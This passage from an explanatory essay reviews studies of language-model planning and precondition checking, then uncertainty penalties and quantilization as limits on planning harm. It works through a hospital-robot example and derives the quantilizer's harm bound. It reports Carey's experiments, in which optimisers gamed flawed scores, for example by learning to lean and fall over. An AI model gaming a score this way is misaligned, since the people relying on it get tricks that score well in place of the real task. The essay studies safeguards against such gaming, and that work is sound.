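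The proprietary models in the study date from 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones, so the percentages no longer measure the best systems, which may do considerably better. But a newer model is not necessarily safer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview planned slightly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but avoided danger slightly less often. GPT-5 had already scored much higher, though Zhang and colleagues could not tell which part of its undisclosed training was responsible.

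### Given the right preconditions

Two other studies test narrower parts of the case for capable planners. In *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025), language models went through a sequence of actions one at a time, checking whether each action was possible and then working out the new state. Wu and Liu tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 14 simple domains, such as stacking blocks and moving crates, and gave the models the preconditions in plain language.

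The models still made mistakes about preconditions. Sometimes they failed to recognize that all of them held, and sometimes they added extra ones, especially GPT-4o-mini. Wu and Liu connect these errors with the qualification problem, but the connection is loose because someone had already written a complete list of preconditions. Both errors make an agent reject a possible action, which may stop it from doing its job but is the opposite of overlooking a hazard. Wu and Liu do not report counts for each type of error, so it is unclear how common these errors were.

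Their results support the claim that checking helps. On a set of block-stacking problems, GPT-4o-mini was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether an action was possible, and every time when it used the step-by-step method. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a domain about moving crates, GPT-4o got slightly worse at the same kind of question. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes on such small problems.

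Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether models can pick out the facts that matter. The model plays a city guide who must direct a visitor to the library. It receives ten facts about the city, including that mimosa is in bloom and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. It must identify which facts affect the route, then revise it when a path closes and the visitor also wants to go to a museum.

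Oka gave this prompt to 13 models five times each and had GPT-4o score the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average of 53.6. GPT-4o averaged 47.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several small models scored ten or less. This fits the view that more capable models are better at selecting relevant facts. But Oka used only one scenario, and GPT-4o scored its own answers as well as the other models'. Oka acknowledges that human judges would have to confirm the scores. The prompt also mentions the unstable building, so the test does not show whether a model would have thought of that danger itself.

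### Penalising uncertainty

One remedy is to make plans less attractive when the model's predictions about them are uncertain. The planner then maximises

score(π) = estimate(π) − k · u(π)

where u(π) is a measure of uncertainty about the plan and k sets how cautious the planner is. For a learned model, engineers can train several versions on different samples of the data and use their disagreement as u. Suppose route A has an estimated value of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while route B has an estimated value of 12 and an uncertainty of 4. With k = 1, the scores are 9 and 8, so the planner takes route A.

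This works well for cornering at 2 m/s. Models with no data at that speed will probably make different predictions, and the penalty will steer the robot back to speeds it has tried. It works less well for the polished corridor. If none of the models has a term for polish, they may all predict that the corridor is empty and quick, which leaves the penalty close to zero. The planner's search can also exploit errors in u, since a plan scores too well when u underestimates its uncertainty.

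### Sampling from the plans people already make

*Quantilization* limits how far the search can go without measuring uncertainty. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. The designer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. The agent ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

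Suppose a hospital has a list of 1,000 routes, and its porters are equally likely to take any of them. With q = 0.01, the robot keeps the ten routes it rates highest and chooses one at random. If one route on the list is dangerous, a porter takes it one time in a thousand. In the worst case, an error in the robot's model puts that route among the ten, and the robot takes it one time in ten, a hundred times as often as a porter. A planner that always took the highest-rated route might take it every time.

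The general bound follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q in the trusted distribution, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. (If an action falls on the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) Therefore, for every action,

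Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.000001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.0001. The agent doesn't need h, so the bound holds without a list of hazards and covers wet polish, glass doors and anything else nobody thought of.

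Quantilizing also protects against unmodelled means, because a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability in the trusted distribution. If no porter ever takes medicine across the roof, the robot won't either, however good that route looks in its model.

The designer chooses q to balance usefulness against risk. If the estimated values of actions follow a bell curve, the top tenth of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top hundredth average 2.67. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds less than one standard deviation of estimated value but raises the limit on harm tenfold.

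Carey compared quantilizers with ordinary optimisers in three simple computer games, giving each system a flawed score to pursue. In one game, the task was to make a jointed figure hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to lean and fall over. In all three games, the optimisers got high scores by such tricks and did badly at the real task, while quantilizers that learned from recorded human play did better at it. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of that play in only one game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The experiments support quantilization more as a protection against exploiting errors in the score than as a way to improve on human play.

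### What the bound presupposes

The bound is relative to the trusted distribution, so someone has to show that this distribution is safe. *When to use quantilization* justifies the trust on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make. That reasoning does not show that the expected harm is as low as 0.000001. If harm means one injury, showing this with the zero-failure bound requires about three million trips by porters without an injury. With only 3,000 such trips, the bound is 0.001, and with q = 0.01 the limit on the robot's expected harm rises to 0.1, which is useless for a hospital.

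The derivation also uses the same h(a) for the robot and the porters, so it holds only if an action is equally harmful whoever takes it. This may be false. A porter in a crowded corridor watches for children and steps aside, but if the record contains only the route, the robot could copy the route without taking the same care. The same problem arises if the porters' records come from the day shift and the robot works at night.

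Harm must also be counted separately from benefit. Suppose the porters' actions have some very good and some very bad omitted effects, which cancel out on average. The trusted distribution then looks harmless, but the quantilizer might select mostly actions with bad effects. Carey proves that the guarantee on overall performance fails if the omitted effects can be good without limit. The derivation above avoids this problem by counting only harm, so the porters' record must also count only harm.

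If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of five steps can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Porters may often take each step but would never choose the combination, such as unlocking the medicine drawer and then leaving the trolley in a public corridor. Quantilizing whole plans restores the factor of 1/q, but then the designer needs a trusted distribution of whole plans. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the hidden costs of different decisions are independent. A hazard that builds up over several steps would violate that assumption.

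Even when the bound holds for each decision, the harm can accumulate. If the bound is 0.0001 per trip, a robot that makes 10,000 trips has an expected total harm of up to 1, which is one injury if harm is measured in injuries. The hospital could choose a larger q, which would make the robot behave more like the porters. If nobody has done the job before, the designer has to construct the trusted distribution from a model.
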